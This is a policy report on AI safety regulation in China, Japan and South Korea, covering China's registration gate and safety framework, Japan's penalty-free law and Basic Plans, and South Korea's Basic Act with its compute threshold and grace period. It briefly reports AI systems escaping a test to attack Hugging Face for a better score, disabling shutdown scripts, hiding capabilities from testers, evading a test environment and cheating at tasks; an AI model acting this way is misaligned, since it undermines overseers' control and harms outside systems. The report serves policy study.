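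Rivalry between the US and China continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US commerce department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using, was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

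The two leaders therefore differ more in their speeches than in their agreements. Both accepted the dialogue and the channel. The United States, whose president opposes "globalist" rules, publicly put pre-release testing on its agenda for the talks, while China's official summary did not include it. Abiri wants the two countries to discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, but still sees American policy as the obstacle.

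### Why China is doing this

China may simply be worried about AI. Analysts told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that an out-of-control system or an AI-assisted terrorist attack could harm both countries. Xi's position has also been stable. He called for human control in October 2023, when the US government was taking frontier risk seriously, and at the White House in September 2026 he said AI development must be "always under human control". If he had taken up the theme only to embarrass Trump, he would have started later. The three subjects in Yuyuan Tantian's article also suggest that the worry is real, because strict reporting rules would oblige China to disclose its own accidents.

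China's 2025 Action Plan, which is addressed to the whole world, doesn't mention catastrophic risk. The plan was a good place to raise it, so the omission is evidence that Beijing doesn't regard the risk as urgent. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both the United States and China want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI as a means of competition, which makes bold joint action very difficult.

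A bid to lead the Global South explains more of what China has done. Xi called WAICO an answer to the Global South's demands, placed its seat in Shanghai, filled it largely with African and Asian members, and offered them training and software. China also gains commercially, because countries that build on its open-source models are likely to buy other Chinese technology. By its own count, those models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times. These motives don't rule out real concern for poorer countries. Many of them lack computing power and skills, and China has promised them 5,000 training places, which nobody had done at Bletchley or Seoul.

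The third possibility is that Beijing mainly wants to look responsible beside Washington. It released its Action Plan three days after Trump's, and in July 2026 Xi said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". But China sets the date of its conference well in advance, and it was already complaining about American restrictions in the Biden years. A vague promise to keep AI under control sounded unremarkable while the United States was chairing a network of safety institutes, but it sounded better in 2025, once the Trump administration had begun to dismiss such concerns.

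These motives can coexist, and speeches are not enough to tell them apart, because China gives up nothing by talking about human control. A commitment that restricted Chinese developers would be better evidence of concern about frontier risk. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. China is a G20 member, so Burnham's proposal that independent experts should check developers' safety work would apply to Chinese companies as well as American ones. As of early December, Beijing had not accepted such checks in any of its own proposals.

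## Does China's policy at home match its message abroad?

China's policy at home matches its message abroad on development but only partly on safety. A company must register a chatbot with the state before offering it to the Chinese public, which is stricter than anything in US federal law, but the checks mostly concern political content and harm to consumers. Chinese officials and their advisers write more frankly about the dangers of the most capable models in domestic guidance than they did in the Action Plan they offered the world in 2025, but that guidance is not binding.

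### The push to spread AI

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a directive called AI Plus in August 2025, a month after the Action Plan. Its first target is for AI agents and AI-powered devices to reach a "penetration rate" of 70 per cent in key sectors by 2027. The target for 2030 is 90 per cent, according to the blog Smart AI Trends (2026), and by 2035 AI should be used throughout the economy and society. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, points out that the directive gives no way to measure penetration and leaves each region to act according to its own conditions.

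Even a vague target can influence local officials. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, their account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, that regional leaders are judged on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A mayor therefore benefits from attracting AI companies but gains little from asking how they test their models.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, continues the drive. The Communist Party's proposals for the plan, adopted in October 2025, called for AI Plus across the economy and, in the same passage, for better AI laws, rules on use and ethical standards. The state is also spending heavily. Caixin reported in October 2026 that a 60 billion yuan national AI fund had invested in a batch of projects, and that the state had finished placing 800 billion yuan of policy finance in areas that include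 AI. On 26 November, the National Data Administration published draft rules with twelve measures to make data easier to use for AI training, according to Xinhua. The rules include a mechanism for controlling risks from the output of AI companies' systems.

Chips are the weak point in China's policy. Beijing told its largest AI companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, not to buy Nvidia's chips, citing security. But people in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind, and that Chinese companies still trained their best models largely on Nvidia hardware, through partners abroad. Several also argued that American export controls harm safety because they leave less computing power for testing. That argument serves companies that want more chips, which they could just as easily use to train bigger models.

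The government also favours open-weight models. DeepSeek, their best-known developer, is now partly state-owned and intends to keep publishing its weights. China introduced new AI export controls in the autumn of 2026, but Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, concluded in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that the controls would not end open-weight releases.

China did not need an American example to pursue AI development. In 2017, it set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) recount in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that China softened its draft rules on generative AI in 2023 to give development and safety equal weight. They trace the latest acceleration to DeepSeek's success in January 2025.

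### What the law makes developers do

China regulated AI early, and one subject at a time. It passed rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on deepfakes in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. The last of these works as a gate before release:

1. A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the public assesses its safety. A technical standard has it test the model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk.
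2. It registers the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and registers the algorithm too.
3. Once the service is running, it must label what the AI produces. Since September 2025 this has meant a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data.

The first group in the list of 31 is content that violates "core socialist values". The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, other people's rights, and reliability in sensitive uses such as medical advice. None covers a model escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon, although the ban on promoting terrorism may apply to some questions about weapons.

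The rules also don't apply to AI that a company builds or uses without offering it to the public in China. So if a Chinese laboratory's agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did, the laboratory would not have broken the generative AI rules, though it might have broken the law on hacking.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first national law with an article on AI. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) described it as part of a turn towards regulating sector by sector. Under the new Article 20, the state will support algorithm research and build infrastructure, as the law firm HSF Kramer summarises it, and will also improve ethical rules and risk monitoring. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new binding duty on AI developers in the article. The amendment also raised the fines for breaches of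 cybersecurity duties and extended the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). These changes could matter if a laboratory let thieves copy a model's weights, but the law was not written with that case in mind.

The rules came closer to frontier risk in May 2026, when the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That term covers accidents such as an agent deleting the wrong files, and most of the worry in China has been about accidents of that sort. A report on agents by the country's main AI standards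 committee dealt chiefly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

*State of AI Safety in China* (2025), as quoted in the essay *Local detours on a narrow path*, describes Chinese regulators as enforcing rules in campaigns, in a way that is "selective and uneven". Enforcing a rule when the party makes it a priority can be very effective for a few months, but it is a poor way to monitor models that change every few weeks.

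### The safety framework

China's most candid official writing on frontier risk is in the AI Safety Governance Framework. The standards committee, TC260, publishes it under the CAC's guidance and has issued a new version each September since 2024. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was meant to carry out Xi's 2023 Initiative. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out ten days before Xi met Trump at the White House.

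| Version | On loss of control | On weapons and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control | AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Adds a sudden "leap" in intelligence, a principle of preventing loss of control, and emergency measures such as circuit breakers and "one-click control" | Adds that terrorists could get weapons knowledge from AI tools that retrieve documents; developers should keep sensitive weapons data out of training |
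| 3.0, September 2026 | Adds signs that AI is starting to improve itself, and reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts or hid what they could do from testers | Adds agents that start a cyberattack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task |

Version 3.0 also mentions models that broke out of a test and into real outside systems to get a better score. It names no company, but the description fits OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face two months earlier. Version 3.0 calls for more research towards agreed rules on catastrophic AI risks.

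The same text calls promoting innovation the "first task" of AI governance. It also treats American-style export controls as a safety risk, since they can cut off supplies of chips and software. It concedes that users can strip the safeguards out of open models and that the developer cannot repair every copy. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found version 2.0's countermeasures to this problem unsatisfying because they amounted to a call for stronger assessment.

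The framework has no legal force. Since version 2.0 it has sorted risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to how intelligent a system is, what it is for and how widely people use it. In *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, expects new national standards to develop from this grading. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to NIST's voluntary risk guidance, but think China is likely to turn its version into binding standards much faster.

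So far, the framework's parts on content have been the first to become binding rules. Labelling went from the 2024 framework to a binding rule within a year. The parts on weapons and loss of control have not made that change, except where the May guidelines on agents took some of them up. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules.

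### The missing law

China still has no general AI law. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. Domestic reasons seem enough to explain the omission. Chinese officials had been loosening rules to promote growth since 2023, and they could change their existing narrow regulations faster than they could change a law. The timing would also fit a response to American deregulation, and Britain shelved its own AI bill at about the same time.

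The idea of an AI law came back in 2026. The justice minister promised in March to speed up research on AI legislation. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that China would accelerate a "basic and comprehensive" AI law, together with separate laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. He also promised safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, Caixin reported. He gave no date.

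It is unclear what such a law would do about frontier risk. Several groups of scholars have written drafts, including one at Zhejiang University that came out in October, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* notes that some of the proposals include extreme risks. One scholar wanted the state to have the power to pause development. These suggestions come from outside government, and a planning agency whose main job is growth may not adopt them. Wang's list of topics would also fit a law mostly about supplying data and chips.

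### Who tests the models?

China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the Western safety institutes, at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its best-known backers are Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that AI would eliminate people if they did nothing.

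The association does not test models. Singer and colleagues found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions, and that its exact tie to the government was unclear. They judge that the party supported it largely to take part in global talks. Its English name puts safety first, but its Chinese name translates as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. Geopolitechs expects WAICO to take over much of the association's role.

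Some of its members do test models. The strongest is probably Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains large models itself and runs OpenCompass, a widely used set of tests. Triolo sees it as China's nearest equivalent to a technical evaluator. But he also notes that its models compete with those it might judge, and that there is little public evidence that it can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to provide access to a model before release. Britain's institute cannot demand access either, but it doesn't sell a rival product.

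The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the industry ministry, invites companies to register for its safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Concordia AI reports that a state-backed benchmark now extends to frontier risks. Priorities are still mixed, however. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led effort in July 2026 whose stated concerns were data leaks and hallucinations (answers that a model makes up). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* covers a report by a major state think tank that accepted loss of control as a real risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

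That ranking may be out of date, since it came before the Hugging Face attack and version 3.0. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries the people who know how to test advanced models mostly lack authority, while the bodies with authority lack the skill. That problem should be easier to solve in China, because the CAC already decides whether a public service may launch. It would need testers more than new powers.

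### What the laboratories have published

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers signed safety commitments arranged through CAICT. A relaunched version in July 2025 said slightly more about frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not sign it, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The same article found that none of the Chinese companies that had joined the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

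The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the most substantial Chinese safety framework with Concordia AI in July 2025, along with test results. For each danger, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that a model must not cross. The researchers tested recent Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-copying. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but most crossed it for persuading and manipulating people. The team could not rule out that most of the models had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

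Those models are more than a year old. Concordia AI has since run a public monitor of frontier risks, which it updates as new models come out. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control had stopped improving. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

Commercial laboratories have begun to change a little. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI noted a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, work at DeepSeek on agents that cheat at their tasks, and limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi models for cyberattacks. Moonshot had a reason to act because its Kimi K3 had got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

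I would not read too much into four news items. Graylin, who talks to these companies, found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. If that is right, they will do roughly what the CAC requires, which is very little on frontier risk. American companies also seem to respond to legal requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five of them with fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached.

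### Is the safety talk for export?

Sceptics say Beijing talks about safety to impress foreigners. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said China used the talks with the Biden administration mainly to gather information and often sent diplomats who lacked technical knowledge. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations rates China's willingness to make and keep strong commitments as "low", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

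The charge that China's safety talk is for export fits the association well but the framework badly. Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 of the framework was aimed mainly at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, because its predecessor had produced domestic standards and because the CAC released it during China's own cybersecurity week, not at the UN a week later. The domestic framework has also described weapons and loss of control since 2024, while the 2025 Action Plan, which was written for foreigners, left out both. If the safety talk were for export, the most alarming passages should appear in the documents for foreigners.

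The framework's language has also reached the top leadership. In July 2026 Xi told officials to watch both "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks from AI, which appear to be two of the framework's three categories. ChinaTalk's May 2026 interview *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* is about right in saying that AI safety has risen on the leadership's agenda but that the leaders have not made up their minds about it.

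China's defenders reply that its controls already go further than America's, as in the Compliance Week headline *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026). They are right about federal law, since Trump's June order rules out compulsory licensing and China requires registration before a public launch. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva security institute GCSP, adds that Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework requires tests for extreme risks before release.

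But the first of these screens content, and the second is one laboratory's own policy. Washington's voluntary review at least tests for one frontier danger, cyber ability, while Beijing's compulsory review was designed to check content. Neither government requires developers to show that a model won't help with a biological weapon. California's law on frontier developers comes closer to requiring this than either government's review does.

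Open weights are harder to reconcile with China's message abroad. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights. Registration governs the services companies offer in China, but not copies that people abroad download and strip of their safeguards. Promoting open models is also state policy.

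Most of the rules that make China look strict are therefore weak evidence of concern about frontier risk. The labels, the algorithm register, the ban on companions for children and the Cybersecurity Law would all look the same if Beijing had never considered loss of control. The more direct evidence is thinner and almost all recent. It consists of the three frameworks, the guidelines on agents, the Shanghai tests and a few changes at the companies. The easiest next step would be for the CAC to add tests for weapons and loss of control to the assessment that companies must already pass. It could do so by revising a technical standard, without waiting for the AI law.

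## What did Japan and South Korea do after the Seoul summit?

Both governments kept their safety institutes and stayed in the international network, but they passed different kinds of law. South Korea adopted binding duties for the most powerful models less than four weeks before Donald Trump took office, then put most enforcement on hold. Japan adopted a law without penalties four months after he took office. When Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments in 2026, Japan promised to strengthen its institute and review its law, while South Korea mainly set out to build powerful models of its own.

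Japan and South Korea are a good test of American influence because both depend on the United States for defence and for most of their AI chips, and both signed technology agreements with Washington in October 2025. If American pressure had decided their policies, they should have similar laws.

### What each had chosen by January 2025

In early 2024 the Japanese government leaned towards strong AI regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, but it moved away from that position before the US government changed its own. A Japanese government study group began work in August 2024 and published a draft report in late December. The draft relied on existing laws and companies' own efforts, with new rules only where those would not be enough. Trump had won the US election seven weeks earlier, which may have influenced officials, but the group had started work three months before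 the vote.

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, during a constitutional crisis over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law. Of the 264 members present, 260 voted for it and one voted against. Such broad support probably helped the law survive the change of government in June 2025, when Lee Jae Myung of the opposition won the presidency.

| Date | Japan | South Korea |
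|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sets up its AI safety institute | |
| September 2024 | | President Yoon aims for a place among the top three AI powers |
| November 2024 | | Opens its AI safety institute |
| 26 December 2024 | Study group's draft report favours a light law | Assembly passes the AI Basic Act |
| *20 January 2025* | *Trump revokes Biden's AI order* | *Trump revokes Biden's AI order* |
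| 21 January 2025 | | Government promulgates the Act |
| 28 February 2025 | Cabinet sends its AI bill to parliament | |
| 28 May 2025 | Parliament passes the AI Promotion Act | |
| 12 November 2025 | | Ministry publishes a draft decree with a compute threshold |
| 23 December 2025 | Cabinet adopts the first AI Basic Plan | |
| 22 January 2026 | | Act takes effect |
| 14 July 2026 | Cabinet adopts the second AI Basic Plan | Government approves a revised decree |

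South Korea brought its law into force on the planned day. It could have repealed or delayed the law at any point after January 2025, while the United States cancelled its reporting duty and the EU postponed its high-risk rules.

### Japan's law without penalties

Only one of the 28 articles in Japan's AI Promotion Act, Article 7, sets out what companies should do. Any business that develops, provides or uses AI should try to use it actively, to become more efficient and create new industries. Its only firm duty is to cooperate with the measures that national and local governments take.

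The other articles mostly give the government work to do. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), the official English version, sets out two provisions that bear on safety:

- Under Article 13, the government writes guidelines for appropriate development and use, in line with international norms.
- Under Article 16, it studies cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights. It can then give companies guidance and advice, or take "other necessary measures".

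The Act contains no fines, inspection powers or compute threshold, and it does not single out frontier models. A company that ignored the duty to cooperate would be breaking the law, but officials could not punish it under the Act. The Act is not a binding rule by this report's definition.

This may matter less in Japan than elsewhere. Japanese ministries have long steered companies through informal requests, which firms tend to follow because they need the ministries' goodwill on other matters. Such requests work on NTT or SoftBank, but are much less likely to work on a San Francisco laboratory that has little other business with the Japanese state.

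The Japanese government left penalties out of its AI law because it thinks the country's main problem with AI is that people use it too little. Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* says the aim is to make Japan the friendliest country in which to develop and use AI. The first Basic Plan says that AI is not yet part of daily life and work, and that Japanese investment lags behind even some smaller economies. Anyone who uses AI to commit fraud or breach copyright is still liable under older laws. Those laws cover misuse by ordinary users fairly well, but no older Japanese law was written for a model that helps someone make a weapon or that attacks a network on its own.

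Japan's aim of becoming the world's most "AI-friendly" country predates Trump's second term, as it appeared in the ruling party's AI white paper in spring 2024. The cabinet sent the AI bill to parliament on 28 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*. This was 17 days after JD Vance's speech in Paris, too soon for the speech to have shaped the bill.

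The Act also requires the government to review it in light of international trends, and the government began that review in 2026.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan's main contribution to international AI policy is also voluntary for companies. As chair of the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023, Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process, which that October produced a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Its eleven actions include testing models before and after release, publishing their abilities and limits, protecting model weights and marking AI-generated content.

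The reporting scheme came later. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched it on 7 February 2025, and it works as follows:

1. A company volunteers to take part and fills in a standard questionnaire on how it applies the code.
2. Its answers cover how it identifies and manages risks, secures its systems, handles incidents, marks AI content and funds safety research.
3. The OECD publishes the answers, so that anyone can compare one company with another.

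Twenty organisations filed reports in the first round, in spring 2025. They included the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which joined even though the scheme began 18 days after Trump took office.

The scheme is weaker than the Seoul commitments in that it does not ask a company to name a level of risk at which it would stop. Nobody audits the answers either. But every company answers the same questions, while the safety frameworks promised at Seoul vary so much that outsiders struggle to compare them.

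Japan also runs a Friends Group of countries beyond the G7 that support the process. Members took on no new duties by joining, so the group is better evidence of Japan's diplomacy than of any country's safety policy.

### Japan's first plan and its institute

The Act required a national plan, and Japan's cabinet adopted one on 23 December 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) is mostly about growth. Its four goals are to use AI more, develop it at home, lead on governance, and adapt jobs and education. The risks it covers include made-up answers, discrimination, crime and cyberattacks, but not biological weapons or loss of control.

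Japan's plan ordered a large increase in testing staff, although its language suggests that Japan was following the United States. The government would "immediately" expand its AI safety institute to about twice its size. The plan's benchmark is Britain's institute, which has roughly 200 people and had an initial budget of about £100 million.

The plan gives no headcount for Japan. CSIS estimated in 2024 that the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff each. If Japan's institute was still that size, doubling it would bring it to 40 to 60 people, less than a third of the British figure. That would be a real improvement, but the team would still be small for testing models that American companies now release every few months.

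The institute has no power over developers. Its early work was mainly guidance, including two guides in September 2024, one on evaluating AI systems and one on testing them by attacking them. Such guides help the many Japanese companies that build products on foreign models, but they don't show the government what a new model can do. To find that out, the institute needs access to the model, and staff and computing power of its own.

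### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's Act, like the EU's, separates risky uses from powerful models. It calls the risky uses *high-impact AI*, which covers systems in areas such as health care, nuclear facilities, hiring, loans and student assessment. Operators of these systems must manage risks, explain results and provide for human oversight. The category for powerful models is *high-performance AI*, which concerns frontier risk. A system can belong to both categories, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out, and its operator then has two sets of duties.

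Under Article 32, the operator of a high-performance system must:

1. identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life;
2. set up a way to monitor safety incidents and respond to them;
3. submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

The third duty resembles the one Trump abolished in January 2025.

The decree that implements the Act decides who has these duties. ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026) lists three conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

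- its training used at least 10^26 FLOP in total;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights.

South Korea took its threshold of 10^26 from American policy. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that the ministry considered regulation abroad, and cites the American standard of 10^26. It notes that California uses the same figure and that the EU's threshold is ten times lower. Biden's order had also used 10^26, but Trump had revoked it by the time South Korea adopted the figure, and the main American example was by then a state law.

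South Korea's threshold is also only the first of three tests, so a model that passes it may still have no duties. In the EU, passing the threshold is normally enough for the duties to apply.

### Does any model qualify?

It is unclear whether any model meets all three conditions. Korean models almost certainly fail the computation condition. Some American models probably meet it, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used well over 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. But the other two conditions are matters of judgement, and ZDNet Korea, reporting in mid-November 2026, named no model that meets them.

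The second condition, that a system must use the most advanced technology, is especially awkward. A developer might argue that its model no longer counts once a rival has released a better one, although the older model is as dangerous as before. The EU avoids this problem because a model above its threshold stays covered until the Commission accepts that it poses no systemic risk.

The Act also applies to foreign companies, and those above a certain size must appoint a representative in South Korea. The draft decree set the threshold at 1 trillion won in annual sales, 10 billion won in sales of AI services, or a million daily users in the country. A company must also appoint a representative if the ministry asks it for material after an incident.

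### Fines on hold

The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The EU can fine a model developer hundreds of times as much. If a company neglects its safety duties, the Korean ministry first investigates and orders it to fix the problem, and can fine it only if it disobeys.

Even this is mostly on hold, because the ministry announced a grace period of at least one year from when the Act took effect. During that time it generally defers both fines and investigations, except after serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the US International Trade Administration. The delay to investigations matters more than the delay to fines. A $20,000 fine would not change a large developer's plans, but without investigations the ministry will learn only what companies choose to send it.

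Some critics consider the arrangement too weak, while others consider it too strict. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece from an association of privacy professionals, argues that the government neutralised the law by postponing its consequences and narrowing its reach. It quotes ministry documents that describe the intended result as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, calls on parliament to remove the law's "blunt regulatory triggers" and narrow its definition of an AI system.

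The first criticism is stronger for frontier AI, since it is hard to find a company that the compute threshold has burdened. But calling the grace period a "moratorium" goes a little too far. Some companies asked for the duties to be suspended, and the ministry refused in December 2025, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The duties have therefore applied since January 2026, and a company that ignores them now could be held responsible for it when the grace period ends.

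American deregulation probably made South Korea's grace period easier to defend, but Korean companies were asking for leniency anyway. The ministry announced the grace period after Trump's retreat and a week before the European Commission proposed to delay its own high-risk rules. The ministry said it had favoured promotion over regulation in view of international trends and the growth of Korean industry, but it did not refer to the United States more directly than that. It said companies needed the grace period to prepare, which is plausible because the final decree came out only shortly before the Act took effect.

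### A place among the top three

South Korea wants to rank behind only the United States and China in AI. Yoon set that goal in September 2024, and Lee's government kept it. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called a law on safety and trust a "cornerstone" of the country's position among the top three when he presented the draft decree in November 2025.

The background section of the South Korean government's plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), cites the American AI Action Plan and China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, both from July 2025, as the moves South Korea has to respond to. The plan names three broad policies and twelve areas of work, including data centres, talent, Korean models, lighter regulation, culture and defence. None of the twelve has safety in its title, although the last covers South Korea's role in global AI policy.

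South Korea's parliament amended the Act on 30 December 2025, three weeks before it took effect, and the changes again favoured industry. The Act's table of contents, published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), includes three new articles, on helping people pay for AI products and on setting up research institutes. It still includes the safety duty, the power to investigate and the fines. The decree implementing the amendments took effect on 21 July 2026. It gives AI products priority in public purchasing and supports start-ups through a state-backed fund, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026).

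The Act gave South Korea's safety institute a basis in law, which the American one lacked. Article 12 provides for the Korean institute, so a minister cannot abolish that provision by decree. The US government needed no vote in Congress to rename its institute in June 2025.

### How Mythos changed Japanese policy

Japan had planned to revise its Basic Plan about once a year. But it published a new draft after six months, in June 2026, with advanced models such as Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, which cites the news agency Jiji Press. The cabinet approved the plan on 14 July.

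Japan's Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) still aims for the most AI-friendly country in the world, and even adds a principle of "trying first" without fear of mistakes. But it takes the dangers of advanced models far more seriously than the first plan did. It describes AI agents that find weaknesses in software, plan an attack and carry it out by themselves, and it worries about one malfunction setting off others on a large scale. The new measures include:

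- a review of the AI Promotion Act itself, in response to the emergence of highly capable frontier AI;
- a fundamentally stronger safety institute with more technical staff, which would evaluate frontier models in order to deter threats to national security;
- a way to feed the institute's findings into ministries' rules and guidelines;
- arrangements for sharing information in a crisis, and for collecting reports of incidents and vulnerabilities from abroad;
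- Project YATA-Shield, a cybersecurity package that warns operators of critical infrastructure, starts with sectors such as finance, and uses frontier models to look for weaknesses in government systems.

The third of these is useful but easy to overlook. Japan has now promised a link to regulation, which Britain's institute lacks. The link will be of little use, though, while the rules it leads to carry no penalties.

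The government has committed to review the Act but has not set a date or proposed a duty. The review could lead to compulsory testing or only to new guidelines. The commitment is still notable because the government had chosen a law without penalties only 14 months earlier. Japan was not copying Washington, since Trump's June order had just ruled out compulsory licensing.

The second plan's approach to risk is still closer to the US approach than to the UK's. Its governance chapter covers cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and malfunctioning agents. It omits models that deceive their operators or resist control, which the ministers' statement at Seoul had included.

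Japan's plan also relies on exchanges with the American and British institutes. In November, amid a surge in cyberattacks, Japan was seeking early access to data on software vulnerabilities from American AI companies, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. The companies have no legal duty to provide it.

### How Mythos changed Korean policy

South Korea, unlike Japan, already had a binding law. It could have used Mythos as a reason to end the law's grace period early, but it concentrated on building AI instead.

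In July 2026 Bae said that the government would develop a security-focused AI model for public bodies, as Lee (2026) reported in *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*. According to Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, Ha Jung-woo, the new head of AI policy at the presidential council on AI, argued on 31 August for building models at home because controls on exports of the best models could return at any time. He cited the American order that had cut foreigners off from Mythos 5 in June.

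In the autumn, South Korea made the largest commitment, a 4.7 trillion won (roughly $3 billion) programme to build a frontier model, due to start in March 2027. It will run alongside an existing project to develop a national model. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reported that it was unclear how the government would divide the work between the two.

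Washington's decision to drop safety rules did not convince South Korean officials that such rules were unnecessary. But American policy did alarm them, and they concluded that Washington might withdraw its models and that South Korea needed its own. Japan reached a similar but milder conclusion. Its second plan calls for "AI Sovereignty", meaning freedom from excessive dependence on any one country or company.

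The frontier programme could also produce the first Korean model to meet the compute threshold. If it does, the government may be funding a model covered by Article 32 of the Act. The safety report would go to the science ministry, which the Act also makes responsible for promoting the industry. The EU has a similar difficulty, since the Commission both promotes European AI and enforces the AI Act, but South Korea would have a direct financial stake in the model under review.

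### What is still open

South Korea is already rewriting its law. In late March 2026, two months after the Act took effect, the science ministry set up a group of 50 people from universities, industry and civil society to consider changes. By September a smaller working group had begun to draft the changes article by article and was also looking at AI agents and robots, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026). The ministry planned to act in the fourth quarter. Where members disagree sharply, the drafters may offer alternative versions of an article. As of mid-November, the safety duty and its three conditions had not changed.

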